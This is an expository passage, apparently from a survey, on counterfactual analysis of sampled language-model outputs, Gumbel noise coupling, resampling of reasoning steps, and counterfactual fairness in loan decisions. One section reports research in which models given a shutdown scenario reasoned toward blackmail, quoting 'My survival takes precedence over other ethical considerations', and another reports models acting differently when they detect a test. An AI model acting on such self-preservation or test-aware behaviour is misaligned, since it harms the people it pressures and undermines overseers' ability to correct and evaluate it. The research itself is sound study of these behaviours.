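$$P(i \text{ wins under both}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-t} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-m_j t}\, dt = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} m_j}$$

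For A, the ratios are 5/3 for B and 2/3 for C, so the probability is 1/(1 + 5/3 + 2/3) = 0.3. B gives the same result by symmetry. For C, both ratios are 5/2, so the probability is 1/6. The total is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.167 = 0.767.

We can fill in the rest of the table by subtraction, because the rows and columns must add up to the original probabilities:

| Actual token | A under the other prompt | B under the other prompt | C under the other prompt | Total |
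|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

If the actual token was B, the model would certainly have produced B for the other prompt too. If it was A, the model would have produced A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.33 and C with probability 0.07.

### Counterfactual stability

The three zeros in the table are examples of a general property. Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced it in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, while studying how patients with sepsis might have fared if a computer had chosen their treatment. They were worried about cases like this one. Suppose four possible outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and a different treatment would change these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The actual outcome was the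 second. If we use the same uniform random number for both treatments and put the outcomes in numerical order, the different treatment would have led to the third outcome. This is odd, because that treatment makes the third outcome less likely and leaves the second as likely as before. If we put the fourth outcome ahead of the third, the different treatment would have led to the fourth instead, and we can't determine from any data which order is right.

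*Counterfactual stability* rules out the odd result. If the actual outcome was i, it may change to j only if the probability of j rose by a larger factor:

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

Gumbel-max sampling always satisfies this condition. Token i was chosen over token j because the sum of its log-probability and its noise was larger. If the log-probability of i rises by at least as much as that of j, and the noise stays the same, i still has the larger sum.

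When there are only two possible outputs, stability determines the counterfactual completely. The refused loan applicant, whose chance of approval rises from 0.45 to 0.55 under the other description, would have been approved with probability 0.10/0.55, or about 18 percent. With three outputs, stability can allow many different answers. In the example, the change of prompt multiplies the probability of A by 0.6 and that of B by 1.67, and leaves that of C the same, so A may change to B or C, C may change only to B, and B may not change. Shared Gumbel noise obeys these limits and gives a 0.767 chance that the two outputs agree. A single uniform number also obeys them, and gives a chance of 0.80 with the order A, B, C or 0.60 with the order A, C, B.

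Chatzi and colleagues warn that stability can fail when the sampler truncates the distribution with top-p or top-k, because a token may drop out of the permitted set even though its probability fell by a smaller proportion than that of a token that stays in. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, count truncation as part of the network's computation. Stability then holds for the truncated probabilities, though not always for the original ones.

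### Sets of possible replies

Under relational laws, we can ignore the probabilities and consider only which tokens are possible. With ideal draws and no truncation, every token is possible under either prompt, so almost no claim about what wording the model would have produced is true. Truncation makes some tokens impossible. For example, top-p with p = 0.75 removes C under both prompts, so the model would not have said C. With p = 0.5, only B remains under the other prompt, so the model would have said B.

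A shared source of randomness also shortens the list, even without truncation, because the actual token then rules out some values of the noise:

| Actual token | Ideal draws | Shared Gumbel noise | One number, order A, B, C | One number, order A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B or C | A, B or C | A or B | A or C |
| B | A, B or C | B | B | B |
| C | A, B or C | B or C | C | B |

If the model actually said B, "The model would still have said B" is true in the last three columns and false under ideal draws. If it actually said C, the output would have stayed C with one order of the vocabulary and become B with the other.

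### Noise from a finished text

Chatzi and colleagues need to save the generator's state while the model is writing. Ravfogel and colleagues start instead from a finished text and infer what the noise may have been. For each position, they take these steps:

1. Draw a value for the winning sum, which has a Gumbel distribution whatever token won.
2. For every other token, draw a sum from the Gumbel distribution for its own log-probability, but only from the part below the winning sum, since we know that the token lost.
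3. Subtract the log-probabilities to get the noise values.

Inferring the noise values from the original text is abduction, the first of Pearl's steps. It yields one plausible set of values, so repeating it can give several counterfactual texts for the same original. If the counterfactual text runs past the end of the original, the method draws fresh noise for the rest, because there is no original text left to infer it from.

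Ravfogel and colleagues use the method to ask what a text would have been if the model had been different. They modified models with several techniques and tested whether each technique affected unrelated text. For each modified model, they had the original version continue 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens, then worked out what the modified version would have written with the same noise. Ideally the texts would not change, but even the most precise technique, which edited one fact in the older model GPT2-XL, changed them by 10 to 15 percent in edit distance, a measure of how many insertions, deletions and substitutions turn one text into another.

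One of these edits moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Of 75 texts that placed the museum in Paris, the edited model would have written Rome in 54.6 percent and kept Paris in the rest. When the city changed, other details often changed too. In one sentence, the Louvre's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108.

Chatzi and colleagues generated replies to 2,000 questions with two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They replaced one random token in the first half of each reply and, separately, one in the second half, and regenerated everything after the change. Reusing the Gumbel noise kept the new text closer to the original than fresh noise did, for both models and also with truncation. In a further test on Llama, sharing a single uniform number kept the text closer than fresh noise did, but not as close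 as reusing the Gumbel noise did.

Shared noise doesn't guarantee a similar text, however. In one story, a captain called Lyra finds a magical island and loses everything she loves. When the researchers renamed her Maeve and kept the noise, the story began with the same sentences but ended with Maeve's lost love returning to her. The new name had shifted the probabilities enough to change one sampled word, and the words after it changed as a result.

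They also asked the models to invent census records, and then changed a person's sex or race. In Llama's records, men and women had the same median income. Yet most of the men would have had the same income or less if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same income or more if they had been men. In Ministral's records, Asian Americans would have had less education if they had belonged to another race, and their jobs would have shifted from technical fields toward the humanities if they had been Black. Only 114 of Llama's records and 158 of Ministral's were usable, so these results illustrate the method better than they measure the models' bias.

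### The case for closeness

Both groups of researchers want the counterfactual text to stay close to the original, and they have a strong case when the goal is to test a modified model. With fresh noise, the two texts would differ even if the modification had done nothing, so a tester could learn little about side effects from a single pair. Sharing the noise ensures that every difference comes from the modification. Closeness also helps a user who wants to change a few words of a reply and keep the rest, and it can reduce the number of samples needed to compare several models.

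Beckers replies that closeness is useful for some purposes and harmful for others. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different reply, and a method that favors similar replies makes such changes harder to find. In his extreme example, the output is a number from 1 to 1,000, and all numbers are equally likely under either prompt. Stability implies that the model would have given the same number to the other prompt, while under the simple semantics the chance of this is one in a thousand.

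Beckers also objects that Gumbel noise has effects that even stability doesn't justify. In an example he takes from other researchers, three outputs have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 under the actual prompt and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 under the other, and the model actually produced the second output. That output is impossible under the other prompt, so the model would have produced the first or the third, and stability permits either. The simple semantics gives these two outputs probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but Gumbel noise gives them 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers is right that nothing we have observed supports the difference. It isn't needed to preserve the output distributions either, because another coupling preserves them, satisfies stability and gives 0.4 and 0.6.

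Ravfogel and colleagues justify using Gumbel noise with a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In that model, each option has a fixed strength, independent noise raises or lowers it on each occasion, and the strongest option is chosen. With three or more options, only Gumbel noise gives the probabilities that a language model computes. But this result applies only if the sampler adds independent noise to each option. The long use of Thurstone's model in research on human decisions isn't evidence that a particular sampler works this way. A sampler that uses one uniform number doesn't, so if such a sampler produced the text, the researchers infer noise that was never added.

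Beckers therefore suggests a way to get stability without Gumbel noise. We start from the simple semantics, exclude every token that the actual one may not change to, and rescale the remaining probabilities. If the actual token was C, for example, we exclude A, and the probabilities of B and C rise from 0.5 and 0.2 to about 0.71 and 0.29. This requires only the output probabilities, so it works with any sampler. Other exclusions could serve other purposes, such as keeping only replies very different from the actual one.

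The drawback is that the result is no longer a coupling. In the example, A can come up under the other prompt only if the actual token was also A, which happens half the time, and then A has probability 0.3. Over many cases the method would produce A 15 percent of the time, although the model produces A 30 percent of the time when given the other prompt. An auditor who added up such counterfactuals would get the model's overall behavior wrong. Shared noise avoids this problem, so it is better for anyone who wants closeness and also needs accurate totals.

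Under the other description, the refused loan applicant would have had a 55 percent chance of approval according to the simple semantics, but an 18 percent chance assuming Gumbel noise. A bank that had recorded the seed and the relevant server conditions could determine whether the applicant would have been approved, instead of relying on either estimate.

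## Changing one step inside a sampled response

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor may want to change part of that reasoning without changing the prompt. Suppose the loan model writes "The applicant has changed jobs twice" partway through its reasoning and then refuses the loan. The auditor might ask whether the model would have approved the loan if it had written something else at that point.

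The text before the sentence stays as it was, because nothing later in a reply can affect it. Barbero's rule and Beckers's agree on this, while Halpern's, which fixes only the background conditions, would draw the earlier text again too. With ideal draws, every later token takes its ordinary probabilities given the new text. If the prompt is x, the earlier sentences are $s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}$ and the replacement is t, then

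$$P^*(\text{answer} \mid \text{actual reply},\ s_i \leftarrow t) = P(\text{answer} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, t)$$

We keep the beginning of the response, insert the new sentence and let the model continue. This is the simple semantics again, with the earlier text added to the prompt.

### Resampling written reasoning

"If the model had not written this sentence" leaves open what it would have written instead. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model choose. They used a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, with an average length of 144 sentences, and treated each sentence as follows:

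1. Keep the text up to and including the sentence, and let the model finish 100 times.
2. Keep only the text before the sentence, and let the model finish another 100 times.
3. From the second set, discard the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers using KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical.

They call the result the sentence's counterfactual importance. If only two answers were possible, and the correct one came up in 60 percent of runs with the sentence and 40 percent without it, the importance would be about 0.08.

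Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were more important than those that recalled facts or did calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until the thirteenth sentence introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first. The chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, misses the importance of this sentence because the model has not yet done the calculation.

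Counterfactual importance compares two distributions over new runs, so it doesn't use the answer that the model actually gave. In the 60-and-40 example, suppose that answer was correct. Without the sentence, this solution would have reached a wrong answer with probability 0.6, although the sentence raises accuracy across new runs by only 20 percentage points.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which two continuations form a genuine counterfactual contrast only if they share the same hidden background factors. A continuation generated without the right background factors is only "conditional generation with causal language attached". Resampling fails this standard if the sampler's random numbers count as background factors. With ideal random draws there are no such factors to share, so whether the objection holds depends on which causal model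 of the sampler we accept.

### Ideas that come back

A model may write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, which makes the idea look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced a sentence again each time its content reappeared. They used a scenario in which an AI system reads that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 replies that led to blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence.

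Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four replacements. Removing them hardly changed the outcome, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points if there were two equally likely outcomes. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. The measure estimates what would happen if an idea were absent from the rest of the reasoning, which is a stronger supposition than a single replacement. The single-replacement measure had shown little difference between types of sentence.

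Researchers can also write the replacement themselves, but the results may mislead. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, handwritten ones had almost no effect on blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and sometimes eliminated blackmail.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, found a likely reason. They changed one digit in the written steps of addition problems, and the model's next step followed the change only 39.3 percent of the time. When the model could continue freely, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3 percent of the 60 continuations they labeled by hand. They conclude that an experiment on a reasoning step can change the mechanism it is meant to measure. In a causal model of the tokens, the law for the next token does not change, but its input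 is now a text the model would almost never write. The experiment correctly measures the effect of that unusual text, but that effect is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary reasoning.

Even after the reasoning is changed, the prompt can also influence the answer in other ways. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints (optional labels in program code) more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until their detector found no mention of being tested. Their main model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model used them 65.3 points more often. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that in four models, most segments of the reasoning had little effect on whether the model refused a request.

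But much of a bias can operate through the written reasoning. Macar and colleagues had a small model decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name and email address. The kinds of sentences in the reasoning accounted for, on average, 77.5 percent of the difference in decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a White man. This figure comes from a regression, not resampling, and the effect was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

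In another experiment, they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favoring a wrong answer, and picked out reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted increasingly long portions of this reasoning after the same question without the hint. The longer the portion, the more often the model chose the wrong answer. The supposition here combines a prompt without the hint and reasoning that the model wrote because of the hint.

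### Changing an agent's action

An agent is a language model that acts in several steps, such as looking up records or sending payments. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for the step that caused a failure by holding the earlier steps fixed, resampling one step from the same model, and running the later steps many times.

Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose a customer service agent looks up an order, decides whether to give a refund and carries out the decision. The look-up doesn't affect the decision, and the agent decides on a refund 60 percent of the time. In the actual run it wrongly gave one. Redrawing the decision lowers the share of runs with a refund from 100 to 60 percent. Redrawing the look-up has the same effect, because the agent then decides again. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose redrawing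 still has a statistically clear effect, which here is the decision.

Beckers's rule would remove part of this problem. If the new look-up were identical to the old one, every later step would have the same causes as before and keep its actual result, including the wrong refund. Shah's procedure resamples the later steps even then, so it measures what other runs would do from that point. Isolating the direct effect of one step would require using the same random numbers in both runs, which Shah considers hard once the runs' texts diverge. Shah has tested the method only on artificial models with known causes.

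An agent's tools can be random too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed, and continued from each with a fixed program in place of the language model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, so only a comparison with the original run could reveal that the restoration was incomplete. The copies differed from that run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position as well removed every difference.

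### Keeping the meaning and not the wording

Sharing Gumbel noise between the actual and the imagined run makes the same tokens more likely, but they may mean something else in the new situation. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, illustrate this with an adventure game. An agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. Had it met a lion, option 2 would have meant facing the lion. We can add some probabilities:

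| Option | With the bear | Probability | With the lion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bold | 0.3 | cautious | 0.3 |
| 2 | cautious | 0.5 | bold | 0.4 |
| 3 | cautious | 0.2 | cautious | 0.3 |

With shared token noise, the agent would have chosen option 2 again with probability 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent. So an agent that hid from the bear is twice as likely to face the lion as it would be in a fresh run.

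Pona and colleagues move the inference to the level of meaning:

1. Classify the actual action, here as cautious.
2. Infer what noise could have led to a cautious action, and use it to find the probability of each type of action in the new situation.
3. Choose among the actions of each type according to their ordinary probabilities in the new situation.

Caution has a total probability of 0.7 with the bear and 0.6 with the lion. If we require counterfactual stability for the two types, the agent would have stayed cautious with probability 0.6/0.7, or about 86 percent. Options 1 and 3 then have a probability of about 43 percent each, and facing the lion has only 14 percent. (This treats the whole step from situation to type as one noisy mechanism, as the paper describes it. The paper's formulas put the noise only in the classification of an action, and where the action settles its type with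 certainty, as here, they reduce to the simple semantics.)

The same problem arises in free text, where shared token noise can preserve a few words while the subject changes. Pona and colleagues modified GPT2-XL so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 40 percent of 250 biographies with shared token noise and in 4 percent with their method. When they changed one token in the openings of Reddit comments, the main emotion changed in 32 percent of cases with token noise and 2 percent with their method. For a small Llama model, the figures were 37 and 5 percent. Their method did less well when another language model chose the categories, but it still did better than token noise in every test.

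The method selects texts that keep the category, and the test then checks whether the category was kept, so these scores show that the method works as designed but can't show that the category would have stayed the same. The choice of category also matters, because if a model tends to give women different professions, holding the profession fixed would hide the bias that an auditor is looking for.

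### An unchanged answer with a random grade

Testers often use a second language model to grade the first one's answers. If the grader samples its output, it may pass an answer on one occasion and fail the same answer on another. Assume that it sees only the answer:

$$\text{prompt} \to \text{answer} \to \text{grade}$$

If the prompt had been different but the answer had been word for word the same, the grade would stay the same under Beckers's rule, because its only direct cause, the answer, is unchanged. Barbero's rule allows a different grade, because the grade is downstream of the prompt. Barbero's framework has no probabilities, but the natural way to add them is to sample the grade again.

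Take an answer that the grader passes 70 percent of the time. Under the other prompt, the model would have given the same answer with probability 0.8 and a worse one, which the grader passes 40 percent of the time, with probability 0.2. If the actual answer passed, the probability that it would have failed is

$$\text{Beckers: } 0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12 \qquad \text{Barbero: } 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.36$$

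The same calculation for an answer that failed, and an average over both cases, give the rest of the table:

| | Beckers's rule | Barbero's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A pass would have been a fail | 12% | 36% |
| A fail would have been a pass | 8% | 64% |
| The grade would have been different | 11% | 44% |
| Pass rate under the other prompt | 64% | 64% |

Both rules give the same average effect, a drop in the pass rate from 70 to 64 percent, but they disagree widely about individual grades. An auditor who looked only at failed answers and graded again would find that 64 percent would have passed under the other prompt. Of those 64 percentage points, 56 come from grading an identical text a second time.

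Grading again also adds noise to the average. If an auditor tested 1,000 pairs of prompts and every pair produced identical answers, the two grades would still differ in about 420 pairs. The measured difference in pass rates would typically be about 2 percentage points above or below zero. Reusing the first grade whenever the answer is identical, as Beckers's rule suggests, would make the difference exactly zero.

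This works only if the grader isn't given the prompt. If it is, the prompt is also a direct cause of the grade, and both rules allow a new grade for an identical answer.

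## Counterfactual fairness when the output is a random draw

Suppose a bank's language model approves a loan application with probability 0.70 if the prompt names group A, and with probability 0.60 if the otherwise identical prompt names group B. The model favors group A. But a refused applicant from group B may not have lost the loan because of her group, since the model would also refuse the same application 30 percent of the time if it named group A. A different model might approve both versions with probability 0.70. It favors neither group, yet running each version once may produce one approval and one refusal.

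### What the definition compares

Discussions of such cases usually start from a definition by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. The idea behind it is that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Let G be a protected attribute such as race or sex, X the other recorded facts about the person, U the unrecorded background factors, and Ŷ the decision. The decision procedure is *counterfactually fair* if, for all recorded values x and g, every possible decision y and every other value g′ of the attribute,

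$$P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow g}(U) = y \mid X = x, G = g) = P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow g'}(U) = y \mid X = x, G = g)$$

Here $\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow g'}(U)$ is the decision the person would have received if G had been g′ and the background factors had been the same. We compute its probability with Pearl's three steps.

One of their examples concerns car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also tend to prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. To add some numbers, let U be aggressiveness, G be 1 for members of this race and 0 for others, and the preference for red be X = 2G + U. A driver with G = 1 and X = 5 must have U = 3, so had G been 0, X would have been 3. An insurer that bases the premium on X alone overcharges this driver because of race, even if it never looks at race. An insurer that uses X − 2G is fair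 because it charges the same premium either way, but it has to take race into account to do so.

Both sides of the equation are probability distributions that depend only on x and g, not on the decision the person actually received. For a sampled decision, the definition therefore concerns the applicant's chances before the draw. In an example from *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025), the question is whether an applicant's 60 percent chance of a loan would still have been 60 percent had he been a woman. If we change only the group named in the prompt, the model with approval rates of 0.70 and 0.60 is unfair by this definition, and the model with two rates of 0.70 is fair.

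### Three tests for a sampled decision

In a supplement, Kusner and colleagues mention two alternatives that agree with their definition less often when the decision is random. This gives an auditor three tests to choose from:

- The *distribution test* is the definition itself. The model passes if each decision has the same probability under both prompts.
- The *same-draw test* is what Kusner and colleagues call a stricter version. The model passes if the decision under one prompt is certain to equal the decision under the other, given the same random noise.
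- The *complaint test* takes the actual decision into account. Given that the model refused an applicant, we compute the probability that it would have approved her under the other prompt, and the model passes if this is below some limit.

Kusner and colleagues take the complaint test from a textbook by Pearl and two colleagues. They consider it useful for assessing an existing decision process but not for designing a new one, because a designer, unlike an auditor of a working loan model, has no decisions yet to use as evidence.

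The distribution test requires no coupling, because each prompt's approval rate can be measured separately. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves a similar result for models of people whose features are partly random. In these models, counterfactual fairness means that two distributions are equal, and the imagined case can use fresh noise of the same kind. The other two tests concern pairs of decisions, so they require a coupling.

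Let s be the share of runs in which the model would approve the application for group A and refuse it for group B. The bounds given earlier for a medical trial put s between 0.10 and 0.40. Since the model refuses 40 percent of applications from group B, the chance that a refused applicant from that group would have been approved under the other description is s/0.40.

With shared Gumbel noise, s is 0.10. In Chatzi and colleagues' illustration of stability, which uses these same probabilities, an output that came up when its probability was 0.6 must come up again when its probability is 0.7. So everyone the model approves under group B's prompt would also be approved under group A's, and the extra 10 percentage points all come from applicants refused under group B's prompt. Their chance of approval under group A's prompt is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. With independent draws, s is 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28,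 and a refused applicant's chance is 0.70, the same as under the simple semantics.

| Assumption about the draws | The two decisions differ | A refused applicant from B would have succeeded as A | An approved applicant from B would have failed as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Gumbel noise | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Independent | 46% | 70% | 30% |
| None | 10% to 70% | 25% to 100% | 0% to 50% |

These figures apply when the decision is a single token. If the model writes out its reasoning first, shared noise may have much less effect by the time it decides.

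Beckers's way of adding stability to the simple semantics gives the refused applicant a counterfactual probability of approval of 0.70 rather than 0.25. Approval and refusal both remain possible in her case, so both keep their ordinary probabilities. But because this method isn't a coupling, its answers imply an approval rate of 0.88 for group A instead of 0.70.

Now suppose both approval rates are 0.70, so the model passes the distribution test. With shared Gumbel noise, it also passes the same-draw test, and no refused applicant would have been approved under the other description. With independent draws, the two decisions differ 42 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), and a refused applicant would have been approved with probability 0.70. With no assumption about how the draws are related, the decisions could differ anywhere from 0 to 60 percent of the time.

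If two decisions are certain to be the same, their distributions must be equal, so a model that fails the distribution test fails the same-draw test under every coupling. If the distributions are equal, at least one coupling makes the decisions always agree. Passing the distribution test therefore means that the approval rates could arise without anyone's decision depending on the group, though the sampler may not actually work that way.

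If a model's approval rate is 0.70 for both groups, two independent runs disagree 42 percent of the time, whether or not the group changes between them. If the rate is 0.70 for one group and 0.60 for the other, runs for different groups disagree 46 percent of the time, but two runs of the prompt with the 0.60 rate disagree 48 percent of the time. So with independent draws, a model that discriminates can change its decision less often when the group changes than when the prompt stays the same.

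Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had several models score CVs and pick the best five from each pool. When they repeated identical runs of GPT-6.1 Sol, the shortlist left out an average of 18 percent of the usual top five. Adding a name or a stated gender, ethnicity or origin to a CV pushed between 4 and 15 percent of the top candidates off the shortlist.

The distribution test seems the best of the three for detecting discrimination, because its result doesn't depend on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens. Kusner and colleagues reject comparing average approval rates across a whole population, because half of the people could face strong discrimination while the other half benefit from it. A similar objection applies to the distribution test, since equal approval rates for one application could hide draws that favor group A and draws that favor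 group B.

The two cases differ, though, since a person who loses because of a lasting trait will probably lose again, whereas people ordinarily get a new random number each time. If a bank derived the seed from each customer's account number, each customer would keep the same random number. Some customers might then be refused every time because of their group, and the same-draw test would be the right one.

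### Replies in free text

For longer replies, identical wording is the wrong standard, since a reply about a woman should use different pronouns from a reply about a man. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, adapt the distribution test to this case. Let H(Y) stand for the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of a reply Y. If the prompts x and x′ differ only in their demographic wording, then every kind of content h should be about equally likely under both:

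$$P(H(Y) = h \mid x) \approx P(H(Y) = h \mid x')$$

They apply this only where the demographic information is irrelevant to the task, because some questions call for different answers depending on that information. They collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts and labeled each pair by whether the demographic difference matters to the task.

Nobody has a general formula for H, so Demir and colleagues use a reward model, which gives each reply a single score for quality. They train the language model so that its replies get the same average score under both prompts. Reward models can be biased, and theirs scored the same reply higher when the prompt described a white or male person. One version of their method therefore swaps the demographic words in a reply and scores both sets of replies under the same prompt.

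Requiring equal averages is weaker than requiring equal distributions. A model that always gave men a mediocre answer, and gave women an excellent or a useless one with equal probability, could have the same average quality for both. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) keeps more information than an average does by comparing two lists of sampled replies and requiring the expected difference between them to stay below a tolerance. How well this works depends on how the difference is measured.

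### Why it isn't enough to compare what is possible

Under relational laws, we could try to test fairness without probabilities, by checking whether the same outputs are possible under both prompts. Nearly every model that samples without truncation would pass, because every reply up to the length limit is then possible under every prompt. (A computer may round a tiny probability down to zero, which is why a few models could fail.)

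A model that approved group A's applications 99 percent of the time and group B's 1 percent of the time would pass as easily as one that treated both groups equally.

Truncation makes the test stricter, but the result then depends on the setting. Take the model with approval rates of 0.70 and 0.60, and suppose that approval and refusal are the only two tokens at the point of decision:

| Setting | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Same outputs possible? |
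|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 70% | 60% | yes |
| Top-p with p = 0.65 | 100% | 60% | no |
| Top-p with p = 0.50 | 100% | 100% | yes |

With p = 0.65, approval alone fills the permitted set for group A, so refusal becomes impossible. For group B it doesn't, so refusal remains possible. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 40, although the network is the same. An auditor therefore has to test the model with the settings the bank uses. Comparing which outputs are possible reveals the discrimination in the middle row but misses it in the top one.

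### A regulator who requires the same decision

*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes how a regulator could certify a bank's loan system. The regulator lists sensitive variables such as gender and ethnicity. The bank can keep its model secret but must disclose what data it collects, which inputs it gives the model and how it computes those inputs from the data. It can also ask the regulator to *allow* certain inputs, such as salary, even though they correlate with a sensitive variable.

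Chockler and Halpern call a system fair if changing an applicant's sensitive data never changes the decision, as long as the allowed inputs keep their values. They point out that other causal definitions, including Kusner and colleagues', only require the probability of each decision to stay the same. Their own definition requires the same decision because they assume that the regulator knows every input, so nothing is left to chance.

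A sampled model has a further input, its random number. One way the regulator checks for undeclared inputs is to enter an applicant's disclosed inputs and see whether the system returns the bank's decision. A model with an approval rate of 0.70 would fail this check 42 percent of the time. The bank could fix this by recording the random number and declaring it as an input. The definition then becomes the same-draw test. The model with rates of 0.70 and 0.60 is unfair, because at least a tenth of the random numbers lead to different decisions for the two groups. The model with a rate of 0.70 for both groups is fair only if the sampler turns random numbers into decisions in the same way for both.

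The regulator would also need to check where the random numbers come from. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a bank may convert salaries into its own currency units, and secretly uses the last digit to encode gender, so that 87,325 becomes 87,320 for a man and 87,321 for a woman. A dishonest bank could similarly try several seeds and keep one that leads to approval whenever the applicant comes from group A. The model's output distributions would be equal, so the distribution test would not detect the problem.

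Chockler and Halpern define a separate kind of fairness for individual complaints, which requires only that this applicant's decision would have been the same with other sensitive data. This is much easier to check than the fairness of a whole system. A system with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible applicants, and Chockler and Halpern prove that certifying such a system is hard in the worst case (co-NP-complete). For one complaint, the regulator only has to run the system on that applicant's data with each of the few combinations of sensitive variables. If the bank kept the random number and the relevant server conditions, these runs settle the complaint of the refused applicant from group B with a yes or a no. If it did not, the answer is 25 percent, 70 percent or a range, depending on the assumption.

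### Changing a name and changing a group

So far, only a few words of the prompt have changed. But if the applicant had really belonged to group A, her salary, address or school might have been different too. Kusner and colleagues' definition includes these further changes. They describe experiments that randomize the names on job applications as interventions on one aspect of race, which they call "race perception".

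The two changes can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a model ignores the group named in the prompt and approves our applicant's file with probability 0.60 either way. It passes the distribution test for a change of name. But suppose that, had she belonged to group A, there is an even chance that she would have had a higher salary, and that the model approves files with the higher salary with probability 0.80. Her chance of approval would then have been

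$$0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.70$$

There is therefore a gap of 10 percentage points, and it comes entirely from the rest of the file. The red-car example shows this even more clearly. If the file never mentions race, an auditor who only changes names has nothing to swap and cannot detect the problem.

*Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) contrasts a comparison that changes only a person's group with one that also changes whatever the group affects. The second comparison requires us "to imagine what that same individual would have been like in another life". In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri use it to assess individual complaints. They call this "fairness given the difference", a phrase from the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann.

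Whether to count the effect through salary as discrimination is a moral and legal question. Chockler and Halpern leave it to the regulator, who may allow salary as an input if the bank can show a business need for it. If the regulator allows it, the test holds salary fixed when it changes the group, and the model in the last example is fair. Kusner and colleagues offer a similar version of their definition that allows some effects of the attribute.

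Allowing an input can also make a fair system count as unfair. In Chockler and Halpern's example, women have low salaries and low impulsivity, while men have high salaries and high impulsivity. The bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so everyone gets a loan. But if we hold a woman's salary fixed and change her gender, her impulsivity becomes high while her salary stays low, and the bank refuses her.

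Chatzi and colleagues measured both kinds of change in census records generated by Llama. In one test, they changed a person's sex and kept every other detail before income fixed. In another, they had the model regenerate the details between sex and income, such as marital status and occupation. The effects on income varied more when these details could change. These results describe how the model represents society, which may be a poor guide to how a real applicant's file would have differed.

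For real people, the larger change requires a causal model, so the distribution test loses its main advantage. It avoids an assumption about the sampler but needs one about the person, such as the even chance of a higher salary. Kusner and colleagues concede that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses a language model to write the alternative files, on the theory that the model learned in training how such facts are related. The result still depends on how accurate the causal model behind the files is.

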